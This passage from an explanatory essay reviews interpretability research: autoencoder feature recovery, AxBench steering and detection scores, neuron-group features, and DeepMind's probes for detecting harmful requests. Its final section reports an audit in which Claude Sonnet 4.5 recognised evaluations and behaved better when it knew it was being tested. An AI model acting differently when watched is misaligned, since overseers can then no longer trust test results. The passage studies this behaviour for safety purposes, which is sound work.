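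The list may also be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction and still miss most of the true features, though real activations may be easier or harder than artificial data.

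Detectors for a single broad pattern have a different problem with rare cases. Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a million prompts include 100 harmful ones. The detector will flag 99 of these, along with about 10,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. It could still be useful as a first filter that uses little compute, if a slower and more careful check follows.

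### Steering a model towards a concept

There is more evidence about changing a model's behaviour. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Intervening in a model like this is called steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several steering methods.

The researchers used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Most of the methods then learned a direction for each concept from 144 examples, half of which expressed the concept. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of that direction to its activations while it responded to an ordinary instruction.

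Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talked about the bridge and ignored the question would therefore score zero. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to pick the best steering strength and the other half to score the methods.

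They also tested detection, meaning how well each method distinguished text that expresses a concept from text that doesn't. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | What it uses | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
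| LoRA | A small set of extra trained weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | A direction from the dictionary | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | A direction from the dictionary | 0.917 | 0.157 |
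| Linear artificial tomography | The main direction along which pairs of examples differ | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | A direction trained to classify examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Methods that were good at detecting a concept were not always good at steering the model towards it. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose an autoencoder feature made detection much better and steering slightly worse. Presumably a direction can reliably accompany a concept without having much influence on what the model writes next.

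Every interpretability method in *AxBench* uses a single direction, so it doesn't compare components with robust patterns. It includes linear artificial tomography, which comes from early work on representation engineering and did worse than the autoencoder features. This counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott, though not decisively. Wu and colleagues note that published feature descriptions are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas, whereas representation engineers usually care about broad traits such as honesty. Prompting did better than every other method, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

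In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame poor labels for much of the autoencoders' failure. They labelled features using tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each match. On several forums, the features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

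The comparison somewhat favours the features. The LoRA score was measured on the original *AxBench* concepts, and prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage. They consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

### Features made from groups of neurons

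Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, build features from neurons that tend to be active together. They put a layer's MLP activations into a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of Z is a feature, made from a small share of the layer's neurons. Y records how much of each feature is present at each token. Its entries can't be negative, so the method can only add features together. Y also shows directly which pieces of text a feature came from.

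To test steering, they amplified one feature at a time while Llama 3.1 8B or the smaller Gemma model continued the words "I think that". They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in each direction, or 112 per feature, and kept the best result. The neuron groups steered better than autoencoder features at every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference in means. Keeping the best result without checking it on new text inflates the scores, although they did this for every method. The neuron groups and the autoencoder features also represented different concepts, some of which may have been easier to steer towards.

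They then looked at features for the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. All seven features shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared group raised the score of every day's name by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores of the other six days. The separation wasn't perfect, since amplifying Saturday's neurons also raised the score of "Sunday" by 0.7.

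These experiments compare one kind of component with another. The core group is more relevant to the case for patterns because it represents what the seven days have in common. To show that it is a robust pattern, researchers would have to remove some of its neurons and check that the model still treats the days as a set.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether autoencoder features help to classify unfamiliar inputs. The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected the features to do well because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts it trains on.

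They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, using activations from the larger Gemma model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Others were only requests to repeat harmful text in capitals, so a detector couldn't succeed just by reacting to alarming words.

A linear probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single autoencoder feature could separate the training prompts well. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

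One reason is that the autoencoder discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its AUROC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe's. Another possibility is that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't give a short description of it.

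The experiment compares two kinds of component, a few directions from a dictionary and one direction learned from labelled examples. It therefore doesn't show that patterns work better than components, even though the successful probe draws on the whole layer. It also didn't test whether the probe would keep working if the underlying neurons changed. A probe's success doesn't establish that the model uses that direction, as the *AxBench* results show.

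The autoencoder did help to reveal a flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this clue and others like it before comparing the detectors, so the linear probe benefited too.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders may be a weak way to act on concepts researchers already have in mind, but are especially good for discovering concepts they haven't thought of. This would matter a great deal for rare failures, because researchers can't train a probe for a problem they haven't anticipated. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives some evidence against this view. It reports that simpler methods were about as good at finding accidental clues in data, and that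 adding autoencoders to a set of simple detectors didn't consistently improve their performance.

### Google DeepMind's change of programme

After these results, the Google DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change in the team's approach. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

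Disappointing progress was one reason. The team also cites self-repair, which makes ablation results hard to interpret, and persistent errors in autoencoders' reconstructions. It spent much of 2024 reducing those errors and now regrets not testing the autoencoders on practical tasks sooner, because nobody knew how small the errors had to be for the features to be useful.

The Google DeepMind team will use components or patterns, whichever works, and would judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by the same practical tests. Critics reply that great scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. The team allows exploration but suggests limiting it to about two weeks before looking for a task to check the findings on. Two weeks is long enough to notice something odd about a model, but probably too short to develop a theory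 of why networks with different weights behave alike.

### An audit of a model that recognised tests

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda (2025) also uses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved more ethically when it recognised one.

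Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction associated with this awareness by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Subtracting the direction from the activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this one direction.

The useful evidence therefore came from a single coarse component, without a circuit or much understanding of how the model recognises a test. The 8% figure calls for some caution, because changing a model's activations can make it misbehave for unrelated reasons. Google DeepMind regards ruling this out as a central difficulty of such research. One check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size from the activations. If misbehaviour rises as much, the increase has little to do with recognising tests.

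Because of the experiment, Anthropic could no longer conclude from a score of 0% on its tests that the model was aligned. This does not show that the experiment changed any decision about release. Such evidence would have more force if developers said in advance what rate of misbehaviour would make them delay a model.

The method also depended on researchers suspecting the right problem beforehand. They knew to compare a prompt that looked like a test with one that didn't because they already thought that recognising tests was the problem. They wouldn't know which prompts to compare for a failure that nobody suspected.
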